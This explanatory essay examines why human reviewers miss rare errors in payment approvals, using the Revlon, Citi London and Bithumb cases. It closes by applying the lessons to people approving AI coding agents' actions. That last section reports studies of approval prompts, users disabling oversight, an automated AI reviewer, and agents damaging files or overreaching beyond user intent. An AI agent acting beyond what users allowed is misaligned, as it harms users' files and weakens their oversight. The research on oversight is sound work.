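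Audit research suggests that general competence cannot replace knowledge of the business. In *Error Detection by Industry-Specialized Teams during Sequential Audit Review* (2002), Owhoso, Messier and Lynch found that auditors who specialised in either banking or health care detected errors more effectively when they reviewed work from their own industry. If trained auditors do worse outside their field, a payments clerk is unlikely to be able to judge amounts in every industry the bank serves.

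A bank should therefore choose carefully who does the plausibility check, or give the checker the missing context. Someone who manages the customer's account may know that the customer is buying one warehouse and could not afford ten. A checker without that knowledge could still do much of the check using the purchase contract or the customer's recent payments.

But the context must not come from the maker's entry. If the maker types $480 million for the warehouse and the software copies that figure into a box labelled "expected amount", the checker is again comparing two copies of the same error. A call to the customer can fail in the same way. A busy treasurer who hears "Can you confirm the $480 million payment to the seller?" might recognize the seller, only half hear the number, and say yes. It would be safer for the checker to ask the treasurer how much the company is paying, and for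 what, without mentioning a figure.

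## Workload, rare errors and ignored warnings

A checker who knows what amount to expect still has to check for it on the day the payment is wrong. People who rely on a second signature assume that checkers stay attentive even when errors are rare. This assumption can fail for three reasons, which people tend to lump together as tiredness. Checkers may have too little time for each payment. They may have enough time but miss errors because they so seldom see one, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Or they may have stopped responding to warnings that are nearly always false, which is called habituation.

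A bank that attributes all three problems to tiredness may choose the wrong remedy. Hiring more checkers gives each of them more time, but it doesn't change the share of payments that are wrong or the share of warnings that are false.

### How often a checker meets a serious error

Suppose a checker handles 200 payments a day, and one payment in 100,000 contains a serious error. The checker will see one about every 500 working days, or two years. If errors occur at random, more than a third of checkers will see none in a given two-year period.

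A checker who reviews 200 payments in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each. That is enough time to compare the fields with the instruction, but not to call a trading desk or read a purchase contract. The checker may skip the plausibility check because there isn't time for it.

More time does not necessarily help people catch rare errors, though. *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* (Kunar, Watson and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, even when researchers told them to slow down or made them wait before answering. The paper also cites a study of more than a million women in which radiologists' cancer detection did not fall as they spent longer on the task. That finding is reassuring about fatigue, but it is little help in judging a checker who has ten seconds per payment.

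### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues asked people to look for a tool in images of overlapping, semitransparent objects. People missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30 percent when only 1 percent of the images did.

Psychologists usually explain this with signal detection theory. Applied to payments, the idea is that each one gives the checker some impression of wrongness, which varies from payment to payment in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Correct payments average 0 on this scale and wrong ones average d. The checker queries any payment whose impression is above a threshold t. Then:

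miss rate = Φ(t − d)

false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If d is 3 and t is 1.52, the checker misses 7 percent of errors and needlessly queries 6.4 percent of correct payments. If the checker raises t to 2.48, they miss 30 percent of errors but query only 0.7 percent of correct payments. The checker can still distinguish errors from correct payments as well as before, but now needs more evidence to query a payment.

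The experiments suggest that rarity mostly changes how readily people report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds shifted by 1.8 standard deviations towards answering that nothing was there (95 percent confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly.

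People may also stop looking sooner. Kunar and colleagues cite eye-tracking evidence that most misses of rare targets happened because people gave up before their eyes landed on the target. Stopping early is usually right, since there is usually nothing to find.

Raising the threshold t is a poor strategy for a bank. In 100,000 payments with one serious error, raising t from 1.52 to 2.48 avoids about 5,800 needless queries but increases the chance of missing the error by 23 percentage points. If each query costs $50 of staff time, the bank saves about $290,000, so the higher threshold loses money on average whenever the error would cost more than about $1.3 million. But the checker notices the time saved every day and may never come across such an error.

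### From the laboratory to a payment desk

Most of the experiments in the review by Caruso and colleagues used targets that appeared 2 to 5 percent of the time, thousands of times more often than the serious error in the example. The closest evidence on much rarer targets comes from Mitroff and Biggs. Their paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches in a baggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players' detection rate was 92 percent for items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent for items that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time. Even 0.15 percent is 150 times the example's error rate of one in 100,000.

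Professional training does not seem to remove the effect. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners. In one field study, researchers mixed 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a screening service. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers, but only 12 percent of the same cancers in a session where half the cases had cancer. A special session differs from a working day in other ways, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Kunar and colleagues cite clinical studies in which changing the share of abnormal images made little difference.

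Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes an experiment in which newly trained airport screeners showed the same pattern. They searched X-rays of five sets of bags for guns, knives and bombs, which were rare in every set except the fourth. They did better on the fourth set, and some of the improvement lasted into the fifth.

Comparing a payment with an instruction is more like comparing a face with a photograph than searching a suitcase. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals also failed to detect fake IDs when these were rare. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes mammograms from the brief signals of older vigilance experiments. A payment is more like a mammogram because it stays on the screen until the checker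 acts.

For two reasons, the laboratory figures may exaggerate the problem for banks. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, which may mean that journals were less likely to publish weak results. The effect was also larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that this feedback keeps reminding people how rare targets are.

A payment checker gets less feedback, but it may be one-sided. Nobody confirms that an approved payment was correct, while each query gets an answer, nearly always that the payment was fine. It is not known whether this raises a checker's threshold for querying a payment as much as feedback on every payment would. I expect it has some effect, but this is a guess, and a bank would do better to test its own staff.

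### Two people looking for a rare error

When rarity makes reviewers miss more errors, the miss rate rises proportionally more for a pair than for one reviewer. If two people each miss 7 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss about 0.5 percent. If rarity raises each person's miss rate to 30 percent, both miss 9 percent. The individual rate has risen about fourfold and the joint rate about eighteenfold. If the two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, the joint rate is higher still.

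Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether a second person helps detect rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and his colleagues tried in 2007, including having two people search together. Only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection of rare targets, and this also raised false alarms. Kunar, Watson and Taylor-Phillips found in *Double Reading Reduces Miss Errors in Low Prevalence Search* that a second reader reduced misses.

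The second result fits better with other findings on simple searches. Wolfe and colleagues (2024) found that most errors in a basic search task were random and did not depend on where the target was or how the other items were arranged. A second person can catch many random misses, as Cymek's blind pairs did, but has the same reason as the first to expect to find nothing.

Changing the question put to checkers may help more than adding another checker. *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* reports three experiments, each with 40 to 44 people, in which participants had to pick the item most similar to a target every time, whether or not a target was there. This greatly reduced the low-prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets that rarely appear. A bank could ask a checker which of the day's twenty largest payments looks most doubtful,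 though nobody seems to have tried this. Planting test errors is another way to make finding errors a normal part of the job.

### Warnings that are nearly always false

Banks also use software to warn checkers about suspicious payments. Suppose one payment in 100,000 contains a serious error, and the software flags 5 percent of all payments and catches 90 percent of serious errors. Out of 100,000 payments, it will flag 5,000, and on average 0.9 of those will contain a serious error, so checkers will see more than 5,000 warnings for each serious error the software catches.

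This warning is much better than the one Citibank's staff saw before releasing the Revlon money, which would have appeared whether or not the payment was wrong. It is 18 times as likely to appear on a wrong payment as on an average one (0.9 ÷ 0.05), but still only about one in 5,600 of these warnings is for a payment that is actually wrong.

The checker in the example would see ten alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to investigate, that takes 100 minutes and leaves about 100 seconds for each of the other 190 payments. The bank would spend over 900 hours of work for each error caught. That might well be worthwhile to stop a $900 million error, but a person would struggle to treat the four-thousandth alarm as seriously as the first. People who approve an AI agent's actions one prompt at a time face the same difficulty.

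A narrower warning could produce far fewer false alarms. If it appeared on only 0.1 percent of payments and still caught 90 percent of errors, there would be about 110 warnings for each real error, and the checker would see one warning a week. But a narrower warning would probably catch fewer errors, so the bank has to choose between reducing warnings and catching more errors.

Checkers can also rely on warnings too much. Kunar and colleagues had people search mammograms with software that marked suspected cancers. People missed fewer cancers when the software marked them correctly, but still missed a large proportion when it was wrong. A checker who learns to look closely only at flagged payments may do worse on the 10 percent of errors that trigger no warning.

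### 711 warnings about one order

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London brokerage, clicked through 711 warnings and started selling $189 billion of shares by mistake. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority and Prudential Regulation Authority each described the error in a *Final Notice* (2024), and together they fined the brokerage £61.6 million. The case involved one trader's order rather than a payment needing two approvals, so it is evidence about warnings but not about second reviewers.

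The trader wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The tool for working out the list of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the value in dollars. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 different stocks.

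The trader checked the total, but in a field that depended on a price feed. The feed was down that day, so the software used a price of −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

The software then displayed all 711 warnings in a single box with 18 lines visible at a time. Sixty-five of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader could not override, and the rest were soft. The trader could press either "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all" without scrolling, and chose to override.

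Reading to the end would have meant going through about 39 more screens. The warning at the bottom should have been the most useful, because it concerned the value of the whole order. Because of the missing prices, it showed no amount, only a message that the total "cannot be found".

Reading one of the visible lines carefully could still have been enough to reveal the error. Most of the soft warnings concerned individual stocks for which the order exceeded $50 million or 30 percent of normal daily trading, whereas a $58 million order spread over 349 stocks averages about $166,000 per stock.

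The hard blocks stopped the parts of the order that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares in a single company. A final confirmation then showed the trader the value of the remaining order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

| What happened to the order | Number of shares affected | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
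| Trader confirmed the rest | 291 | $196 billion |
| Trading system did not accept part of it | 7 | $7 billion |
| Trading system suspended part of it during selling | 242 | $163 billion |
| Brokerage actually sold | 283 | $1.4 billion |

Automatic limits were mainly responsible for containing this error, and a better one would have prevented it. The firm's New York desk had used a hard limit on the total value of an order since 2013, and by the time of the error it was set at $4 billion. London had no such limit until eleven days after the error.

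Workload was a problem for the people monitoring the trading. The team responsible was on scheduled leave and had had a vacant post for a year, so a desk that normally monitored clients' orders was covering for it. That desk received 284 alerts about unusually large orders in six seconds and did not escalate them. While European share prices fell, its staff were answering clients' questions, calling other desks and reading the news to find out why. A separate team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled.

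### Whether the trader had learned to ignore warnings

The law firm Linklaters suggests in *The Citi fat finger fines and UI design* that the screen may have trained traders to override warnings over time. Some evidence supports this. In November 2020, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that correctly warned that the software would apply price limits to an order. The limits, which resulted from a faulty software update, delayed the trade. The trader said the pop-up appeared often because of problems with market data and price limits.

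That August, internal auditors had reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders' overrides were appropriate. The firm was therefore unlikely to notice if traders had begun to override every warning. It could have measured habituation directly by recording how often each warning appeared, how quickly traders dismissed it and how often it was correct.

But the trader in May 2022 had a reason besides habit to dismiss the warnings. They had just checked the value and seen the number they expected, so they may have assumed that the warnings came from the missing market data. Someone who had never seen the warning box before might have done the same. The case shows that a person can dismiss hundreds of valid warnings at once, but it doesn't show how much habit contributed.

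### When a huge amount does not stand out

The signal detection model partly supports the objection that an enormous amount should stand out however tired or bored the reviewer is. The table uses the same two thresholds as before but varies how different the error looks from a correct payment.

| How different the error looks (d) | Miss rate at the lower threshold | Miss rate at the higher threshold |
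|---|---|---|
| 1 (slightly odd) | 70% | 93% |
| 3 (clearly odd) | 7% | 30% |
| 5 (absurd) | 0.03% | 0.6% |

An error's rarity hardly matters if the error looks absurd, but a large amount doesn't always look absurd. The $894 million sent to Revlon's lenders was an ordinary sum for a loan repayment. The London trader was offsetting part of a client trade worth more than $1 billion, so large numbers were routine on that desk too. Even so, $196 billion was far outside any normal range.

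People also can't notice an unusual amount if the screen doesn't show it. Citibank's final warning in 2020 did not include the amount, and neither did the 2022 warning about the total.

The final confirmation is a harder case for the objection, because it did show $196 billion, over 3,000 times what the trader intended. The model assumes that the reviewer takes in the number, but a person who believes they have already checked it may not. Eleven minutes later, the same trader checked another screen to see how the client's trade had changed the desk's overall position. They expected about plus $1.1 billion, saw minus $800 million and growing quickly, and realized at once that something was wrong. This number was far smaller than $196 billion, but this time the trader was looking for a particular figure.

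## Checks that catch what signatures miss

The number that finally alerted the London trader was useful because it would have been close to plus $1.1 billion if the order had been right. A further check is informative to the extent that its result depends on whether the payment is right. A third signature can be uninformative, because an approver who shares the maker's false belief will sign whether or not the payment is right.

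A check is more likely to pass the test if it uses information the earlier reviewers didn't, or if the person doing it hasn't seen the first answer. It also helps to look at what the payment will do instead of how somebody entered it. In the earlier example with easy and hard errors, two reviewers let through 475 of 10,000 errors, 451 of them hard. Suppose the bank adds a check that catches half of the hard errors and none of the easy ones. About 250 errors then get through, fewer than the 300 or so that would get past ten reviewers.

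### Typing the payment twice

In blind re-entry, a second person fills in an empty form from the customer's instruction, and software holds the payment if this entry differs from the first person's. The second person sees no figure on the screen to agree with, and the comparison doesn't depend on anyone's attention. Researchers who type up paper records call this double entry and have tested it against methods more like ordinary maker-checker approval.

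One such method is visual checking, in which a person compares the finished entry with the paper original. In *Double entry and read aloud identify more errors than visual checking* (2011), visual checking left 25 times as many errors in the data as double entry. Reading the entries aloud worked much better than visual checking, and its difference from double entry was small enough to be due to chance. But an earlier study by Kawado and colleagues (2003) found a clear difference, with double entry catching 88.3 percent of errors and reading aloud 59.5 percent.

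In the largest of these experiments, reported in *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods*, Barchard, Freeman and colleagues (2019) planted errors in 20 data sheets and randomly assigned 412 undergraduates to find and correct them by one of four methods. Double entry was substantially more accurate than the others, though slower. But whenever students using it made errors, they had made the two entries match, sometimes by adding a new error.

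Payment staff would also be tempted to copy each other. If the software shows that one person typed $480 million and the other $48 million, copying is the quickest way to clear the message. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person, who would concentrate on the original record. In six-eye approval, this would be a good job for the approver, who would then have the specific task of finding the correct amount in the customer's instruction.

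Much of the benefit of double entry seems to come from the empty form and the automatic comparison, and less from the second person. According to *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a paper on trials of a drug for intestinal worms, double entry works better than the alternatives even when one person types everything twice. A bank would still want two people, because someone working alone will probably read an ambiguous instruction the same way both times and could also steal.

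Results outside the laboratory are more modest. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, a meta-analysis, reports an error rate of 0.29 percent of fields for single entry and 0.14 percent for double entry. The second rate is about half the first, but the figures come from different projects, and teams may choose double entry for their more difficult forms.

The same meta-analysis gives an error rate of 6.57 percent for medical record abstraction, in which someone reads a patient's file to find the information a study needs. People doing this have to interpret the file as well as copy from it. If they take the wrong information, typing it twice will produce two matching wrong entries. Blind re-entry has the same limit in a bank. It would have caught the Revlon error only if the second person knew the rule about FRONT and FUND.

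Double entry roughly doubles the typing and produces false alarms when two people write the same thing differently, such as "Ltd" and "Limited", so the software should probably compare only the amount, currency, account number and date. A bank that tries it should also allow for a settling-in period. *The data management of a phase III efficacy trial* describes a vaccine trial in the Philippines in which two clerks typed each form into separate databases. Error rates took six to seven months to stabilize, so a one-month pilot might mislead the bank about how much double entry helps.

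### Limits on amount and unit

A hard limit stops any payment above a set size, whoever has approved it. It works as well on the two-hundredth payment of the day as on the first. It doesn't stop errors below the limit, and lowering the limit blocks more payments that customers want.

The bank also has to decide which payments to add together before applying the limit. Citibank's $894 million of principal went to 315 lenders, an average of about $2.8 million each. A limit of $100 million on each payment would probably have let nearly all of that money through, while the same limit on the total for the loan would have stopped it. The London brokerage's hard blocks had the same gap because they applied to orders in single companies rather than to the combined total.

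Software could also hold any payment in a currency that the customer has never used. This would have caught the yen error if the Japanese firm had always paid in yen, but it would also needlessly delay the firm's first real payment in dollars. It wouldn't help a firm that pays in both currencies every week.

### Paying out no more than the client has sent

A fixed limit is crude because the right maximum varies from payment to payment. The bank can sometimes set a much better limit from its record of money received.

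On 11 August 2020 Revlon had sent Citibank only enough for about $7.8 million of interest. The bank could have applied this rule to payments leaving it for that loan:

block the payment if money already paid out + proposed payment > money received from the client

The bank had received $7.8 million and had not yet paid anything out. The proposed payments came to about $901.8 million, which was $894 million more than it had received, so the rule would have blocked the release. If the maker had filled in all three fields, the principal would have stayed in the wash account, and the rule would have allowed the proposed payments of $7.8 million.

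The record of incoming money was separate from the entry that misled the reviewers, so the rule would have worked even though nobody on the team understood FRONT and FUND. The team might still have blamed the software, but the money would have stayed at Citibank in the meantime, and the result would have been a late interest payment.

The rule would need to take each payment's destination from the finished payment message, not from the boxes the maker ticked. If it relied on the PRINCIPAL field, it would treat the $894 million as an internal transfer and repeat the team's error.

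The rule would sometimes block a legitimate payment. If Revlon's transfer had been delayed overnight and Citibank had agreed to pay the lenders on time and collect from Revlon in the morning, the rule would have blocked the $7.8 million payment because the bank had not yet received any money. The same would have happened if Revlon's money had arrived but a clerk had credited it to another loan. A rule that counts only the borrower's money would also block every payment of a new loan to a borrower, because that money comes from the lenders.

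One solution is to let payments exceed receipts by up to $10 million. The late transfer would then no longer cause a false alarm, and the rule would still stop the $894 million, but it would also let through any error smaller than $10 million. Alternatively, the bank could let a senior employee override the block after writing down where the missing money will come from. The employee could explain the late transfer by writing that Citibank is lending Revlon $7.8 million until the next day, but would probably have no explanation for the $894 million.

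Comparing totals cannot detect a payment of the right amount to the wrong lender. It also gives little protection when the client has plenty of cash. If the company buying the warehouse keeps $500 million at the bank, its balance would cover a mistaken payment of $480 million.

### Showing the total and waiting before release

Even when the bank has no figure for an automatic rule, a reviewer may know roughly how much money should leave. A preview shows the reviewer the total cash about to leave the bank, excluding internal transfers, and who will receive it. Komischke proposed a similar screen after the Revlon error. It would be better still if the reviewer typed in the total they expect before seeing the preview, because people can easily persuade themselves that a number they have just seen is the one they had in mind.

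This check takes a few seconds and produces a false alarm when the reviewer has forgotten a fee or a second recipient. It misses an error when the reviewer also expects the wrong total. The software must calculate the preview from the messages it is about to send. If any data is missing, as the prices were on the London trader's screen, the software should block the payment instead of showing a number that may be wrong.

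A hold keeps an approved payment at the bank for a set time before release, but the delay does not find errors by itself. Citigroup's $81 trillion credit waited until the next business day and still went through.

A hold is useful if somebody will learn something before it ends. For example, the bank could tell the customer the amount and let them object, or an employee could reconcile payments that are still waiting to go. If the Revlon payments had still been at the bank when Raj did his reconciliation, and he had compared them with the amounts he expected to send, he would probably have cancelled them.

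At an interest rate of 5 percent a year, holding $48 million overnight costs about $6,600. That is a small price for protecting one payment against error, but the company might lose the warehouse if the money arrives a day late. If the bank held every payment, customers would soon mark all of them as urgent. Holds make more sense for payments that are unusual for the customer and have no deadline that day.

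### The payout of 620,000 bitcoin

Bithumb, a South Korean cryptocurrency exchange, had almost none of these checks in place on 6 February 2026, when it made the same kind of unit error as Samsung Securities. It meant to pay 249 promotion winners a total of 620,000 won (about $420), according to Financial News' *60 Trillion Won Printed Out of Thin Air* (2026). An employee entered the amount in bitcoin instead of won, and the system credited the winners with 620,000 bitcoin, worth about 60 trillion won. One bitcoin was worth roughly 98 million won, so the error multiplied the value of the payout by that factor.

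Bithumb's latest quarterly report had shown that it held 42,794 bitcoin, of which only 175 were its own. It could credit customers with more than 14 times what it held because their balances are entries in an internal ledger. The National's *Bitcoin blunder* (2026) explains that exchanges update these entries first and later settle on the blockchain, the public record of bitcoin transactions. When a lawmaker asked, chief executive Lee Jae-won said the system could "in theory" have credited 10 million bitcoin by mistake, according to Financial News' *‘60 Trillion Won Ghost Coin Scandal’ Exposes Lax Oversight by Financial Regulators* (2026).

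Lee also said that Bithumb used to require several people to approve such payments, but left this step out while upgrading its system. Kim (2026) reports in *Bithumb 'ghost coin' incident happened two more times* that lawmakers heard the payout had needed approval only from an employee at assistant manager level. The case therefore shows what can happen without a proper second review, not how several reviewers can miss an error. A second person might have caught the error, but not by comparing only the digits with the promotion's budget, because both figures were 620,000.

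Bithumb's automatic fraud detection did not work properly either. The Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb Bitcoin Mistaken Payment Incident*, which summarizes a report by South Korea's central bank, says an employee discovered the error by looking at a test account included in the promotion. The account showed what a winner had actually received. If Bithumb had credited the test account first and checked it before paying anyone else, it would have had only one wrong balance to correct.

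The exchange took 20 minutes to notice the error and another 20 to respond. By then customers had sold 1,788 bitcoin, and the price on Bithumb had briefly fallen from about 98 million won to 81 million. Other customers sold in panic or lost bitcoin they had put up as security for loans. Bithumb recovered 618,212 of the bitcoin by the next day, as heise online reported, and bought more from other exchanges to cover those its customers had sold. It later paid users about 2.5 billion won ($1.6 million) in compensation (Lee, 2026, *Bithumb's bitcoin payout blunder results in $1.6 mil. compensation*).

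Lee told lawmakers that Bithumb had made about two very small mistaken payouts before and recovered both. Its response to the large one included mandatory multi-step approval and round-the-clock software to detect abnormal transactions (Financial News, 2026).

### What South Korea's regulator asked for

The Financial Services Commission and other authorities inspected the country's five major exchanges and found similar weaknesses elsewhere. *하루 한 번 대사하던 거래소 3곳, 5월까지 5분 단위로* (채, 2026) reports that four of the five paid out on the approval of a single employee or department head, and that four did not automatically compare planned payouts with actual ones. The Commission announced its remedies that April in *Real-Time Balance Reconciliation and Enhanced Internal Control Required for Virtual Asset Exchanges* (2026). The table shows how each remedy would probably have affected the Bithumb error.

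| Remedy | Probable effect on the Bithumb error |
|---|---|
| Automatic block if the unit or quantity differs from the plan | Stops it, provided the plan was in won |
| Cross-check by a third party when staff enter the payment | Stops it if that person checks the unit |
| More levels of authorisation for larger payments | Brings in senior staff only if the software values the payout correctly |
| Separate account for high-risk payments such as rewards | Stops it if the account holds only the prize money |
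| Reconciliation every five minutes, with automatic suspension of trading | Leaves the first credit in place but gives customers less time to sell |

The automatic block is the most direct remedy, and it should cause few false alarms because a promotion has a fixed budget. But if the same employee writes the plan and enters the payment, both may mistakenly be in bitcoin, and the software will allow the payment because they match. The separate account works like the funding rule for the Revlon payment, since an exchange cannot pay out prize money that it never put into the account.

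Three of the five exchanges had been comparing their ledgers with their actual holdings only once a day. If errors happen at random times, the average delay before the next comparison is 12 hours with daily checks and two and a half minutes with checks every five minutes. 채 reports that the authorities chose five minutes after considering processing times, the load on computer systems and what exchanges were already achieving. The head of the Financial Supervisory Service had earlier told lawmakers that five minutes was "very long". His criticism was reasonable, because a customer can sell bitcoin in seconds.

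Frequent comparisons also produce false alarms when one system records a transaction slightly before another. If each alarm suspended trading, a harmless delay would lock out every customer. The Commission therefore wants specific criteria for suspending trading, and would suspend it only for large mismatches.

Fast reconciliation is less valuable to a bank sending money over Fedwire than it was to Bithumb, which could reverse most of its error because most of the bitcoin had never left its own ledger. If Citibank had reconciled the Revlon payment five minutes after release, it would have found the error some fifteen hours sooner, but it would still have had to ask the lenders to return the money. It could at least have contacted them before they used it, and stopped any similar payments not yet sent.

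The Commission planned to have the reconciliation systems running by May 2026. In November it published a bill that would require regular checks of customers' assets, as well as internal controls comparable to those of financial companies. Yonhap reported that the bill would also make exchanges liable for customers' losses from hacking and system failures even when the exchange was not at fault.

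### Planting errors to measure reviewers

To choose sensibly among these checks, a bank needs a rough idea of how many errors its reviewers miss. Real errors are too rare to provide an estimate, so the bank has to plant some, as Barchard and colleagues did with their data sheets. Managers would put false payments into the normal queue and record how many the reviewers approve.

Suppose a checker sees 100 planted errors over several months and approves 10. The estimated miss rate is 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 18 percent. This estimate is imprecise, but it is much better than inferring from two years without an incident that the checker misses nothing.

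Planted errors can also measure the dependence between reviewers. The bank would send each one to both the checker and the approver, whatever the first of them decided. Suppose the checker misses 20 of 200, and the approver misses 11 of those 20. If the approver misses 10 percent of errors when reviewing alone, Swain and Guttmann's formula can be rearranged to find d:

d = (0.55 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.5

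This is called high dependence, and it would mean that the bank's approver adds much less protection than a 10 percent miss rate suggests. With only 20 cases the estimate is rough, so the bank would need to keep collecting data.

Frequent tests might keep reviewers alert too, as bursts of frequent targets did in Wolfe's experiments, though probably with more false alarms. One planted error a day among 200 payments would be about 500 times as frequent as the real serious errors in the earlier example. The bank would have to make sure an approved test payment never left the bank, for instance by using account numbers that cannot receive money.

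The main limitation is that managers can plant only errors they have thought of. Before August 2020, a manager who shared the Revlon team's belief might have planted an entry with the wash account in PRINCIPAL alone as an example of a correct payment. Near misses are a better source of test errors because they include errors that people have made. Citigroup could have started with its ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024.

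### Why people should still approve payments

Theft is the strongest reason for a bank to keep the second signature, even though automatic checks are much better at catching some errors and dropping it would save staff time. An employee who knows that the automatic limit is $5 million can steal $4.9 million, and one who can change the limit can steal more. A colleague is harder to predict and may question a payment that breaks no rule. The bank also needs a second person to approve changes to the limits and the payment software. Bithumb, for example, lost its approval step in an upgrade.

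Accountability is a weaker argument for requiring several signatures. Unlike a software rule, a named approver has the authority to refuse a payment and has to explain afterwards why they approved it. But this requires one person who is clearly responsible, and adding approvers may make each one feel less responsible, as the experience of the nurses who gave up double checks suggests.

People are also needed to handle events that nobody planned for. Suppose the seller of the warehouse phones the bank's client to call off the deal an hour after the maker has entered the payment. The amount, currency and account are still correct and the funds are available, so no automatic check will stop the payment, but a person who has heard the news can. Somebody must also be able to investigate and release a proper payment when the funding rule blocks it because a client's transfer is late.

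Reviewers may start to rely too heavily on the automatic checks, much as Cymek's second inspectors relied on an accurate partner. A reviewer who knows that software has already compared the digits has little reason to compare them again. It would be better to ask reviewers to spend the two minutes finding out what the payment is for and how much it should be instead.

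## How well people catch errors when approving AI agents' actions

People who approve AI agents' actions do a job similar to a payment checker's, with the agent as the maker. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions in other software, such as editing files or sending payments. Many agents stop before certain actions and show an approval prompt, where a person allows or refuses the action.

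Most of the direct evidence on how well people catch errors when approving AI agents' actions dates from 2026 and concerns coding agents, which write and run software on a programmer's computer.

### What an approval prompt shows

A coding agent does much of its work by issuing commands, lines of text that tell the computer to run a program. A typical approval prompt shows the command and lets the person allow it, refuse it, or allow it and stop the agent from asking about similar commands. It doesn't show what the command will do to the person's files.

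*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a command that runs whatever instructions are in the file setup.py. The file may install a program, as its name suggests, or it may delete a folder, and the approval prompt looks the same either way. The prompt is as uninformative as the warning Raj saw before the Revlon payment. To judge the command, the person would have to read the file and any other files it uses.

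Long commands can be just as hard to judge. When a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file, the approval prompt showed a script that checked whether the file existed, made the change and then searched the file for the old and new words. Someone who doesn't write such scripts would struggle to see that it changed only one word.

Three of the six coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared request the user's approval before changing a file inside the user's project.

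Zhong and colleagues analysed 290 public reports of agents damaging or leaking files, or of weaknesses that could let them do so. The user's review was a factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not give the user enough information to make an informed decision. A few reports involved both problems.

We can't tell from these counts how often approval fails, because people post about a lost folder but not about a bad command they refused. The counts do suggest that clearer prompts would solve only part of the problem. People who have switched prompts off won't see the clearer ones, unless these are useful enough to persuade them to turn prompts back on.

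### How often people approve, and how often they stop the questions

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93 percent.

Many users also arrange to see fewer prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. According to Anthropic, 62 percent of users have at some point either switched prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can run almost any program. Others write rules that approve certain commands in advance. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python", a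 rule that covers even programs that haven't been written yet.

Rules written in advance may stop fewer bad actions than case-by-case approval. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is a randomized study of actions that go beyond what the user wanted. The first 94 participants blocked 25 percentage points less overreach when they wrote their own policies than when they approved actions as they came up. Case-by-case approval was also unreliable, since people using it approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that the prompts showed them.

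People can turn off approval prompts and still supervise an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that this share rose to more than 40 percent by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. They may have been watching for trouble instead of approving each step.

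This is a sensible way to supervise work that the user can undo, but it is less useful for an action that does immediate damage, such as deleting the only copy of a file. Interruptions are also an imperfect measure of vigilance, since users sometimes interrupt an agent only because it is slow.

### Why a high approval rate does not prove careless review

An approval rate of 97 percent sounds like evidence that people click without reading. But the rate depends mostly on how many requests deserve approval:

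share of prompts refused = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the share of prompts that are dangerous, c is the share of dangerous prompts the person refuses, and f is the share of safe prompts the person refuses.

Two people can approve the same share of an AI agent's commands but catch very different shares of the dangerous ones. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous. A person who refuses every dangerous command and 2.9 percent of the safe ones, perhaps because they would prefer another method, approves 97 percent of all commands. A person who reads nothing and refuses 3 percent at random also approves 97 percent, but catches on average only 3 percent of the dangerous commands.

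OpenAI's automated reviewer is a real example of a high approval rate combined with good detection. It is a separate AI system that decides whether Codex may act outside a restricted area of the computer. Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1 percent of such requests in the company's own work and refused 90.3 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped.

Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks the 97 percent figure suggests that many users approve by reflex. It points out that the same users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task. This is some evidence that people read plans more closely, but they also have more reasons to reject a plan, since a safe plan may still not be what they want.

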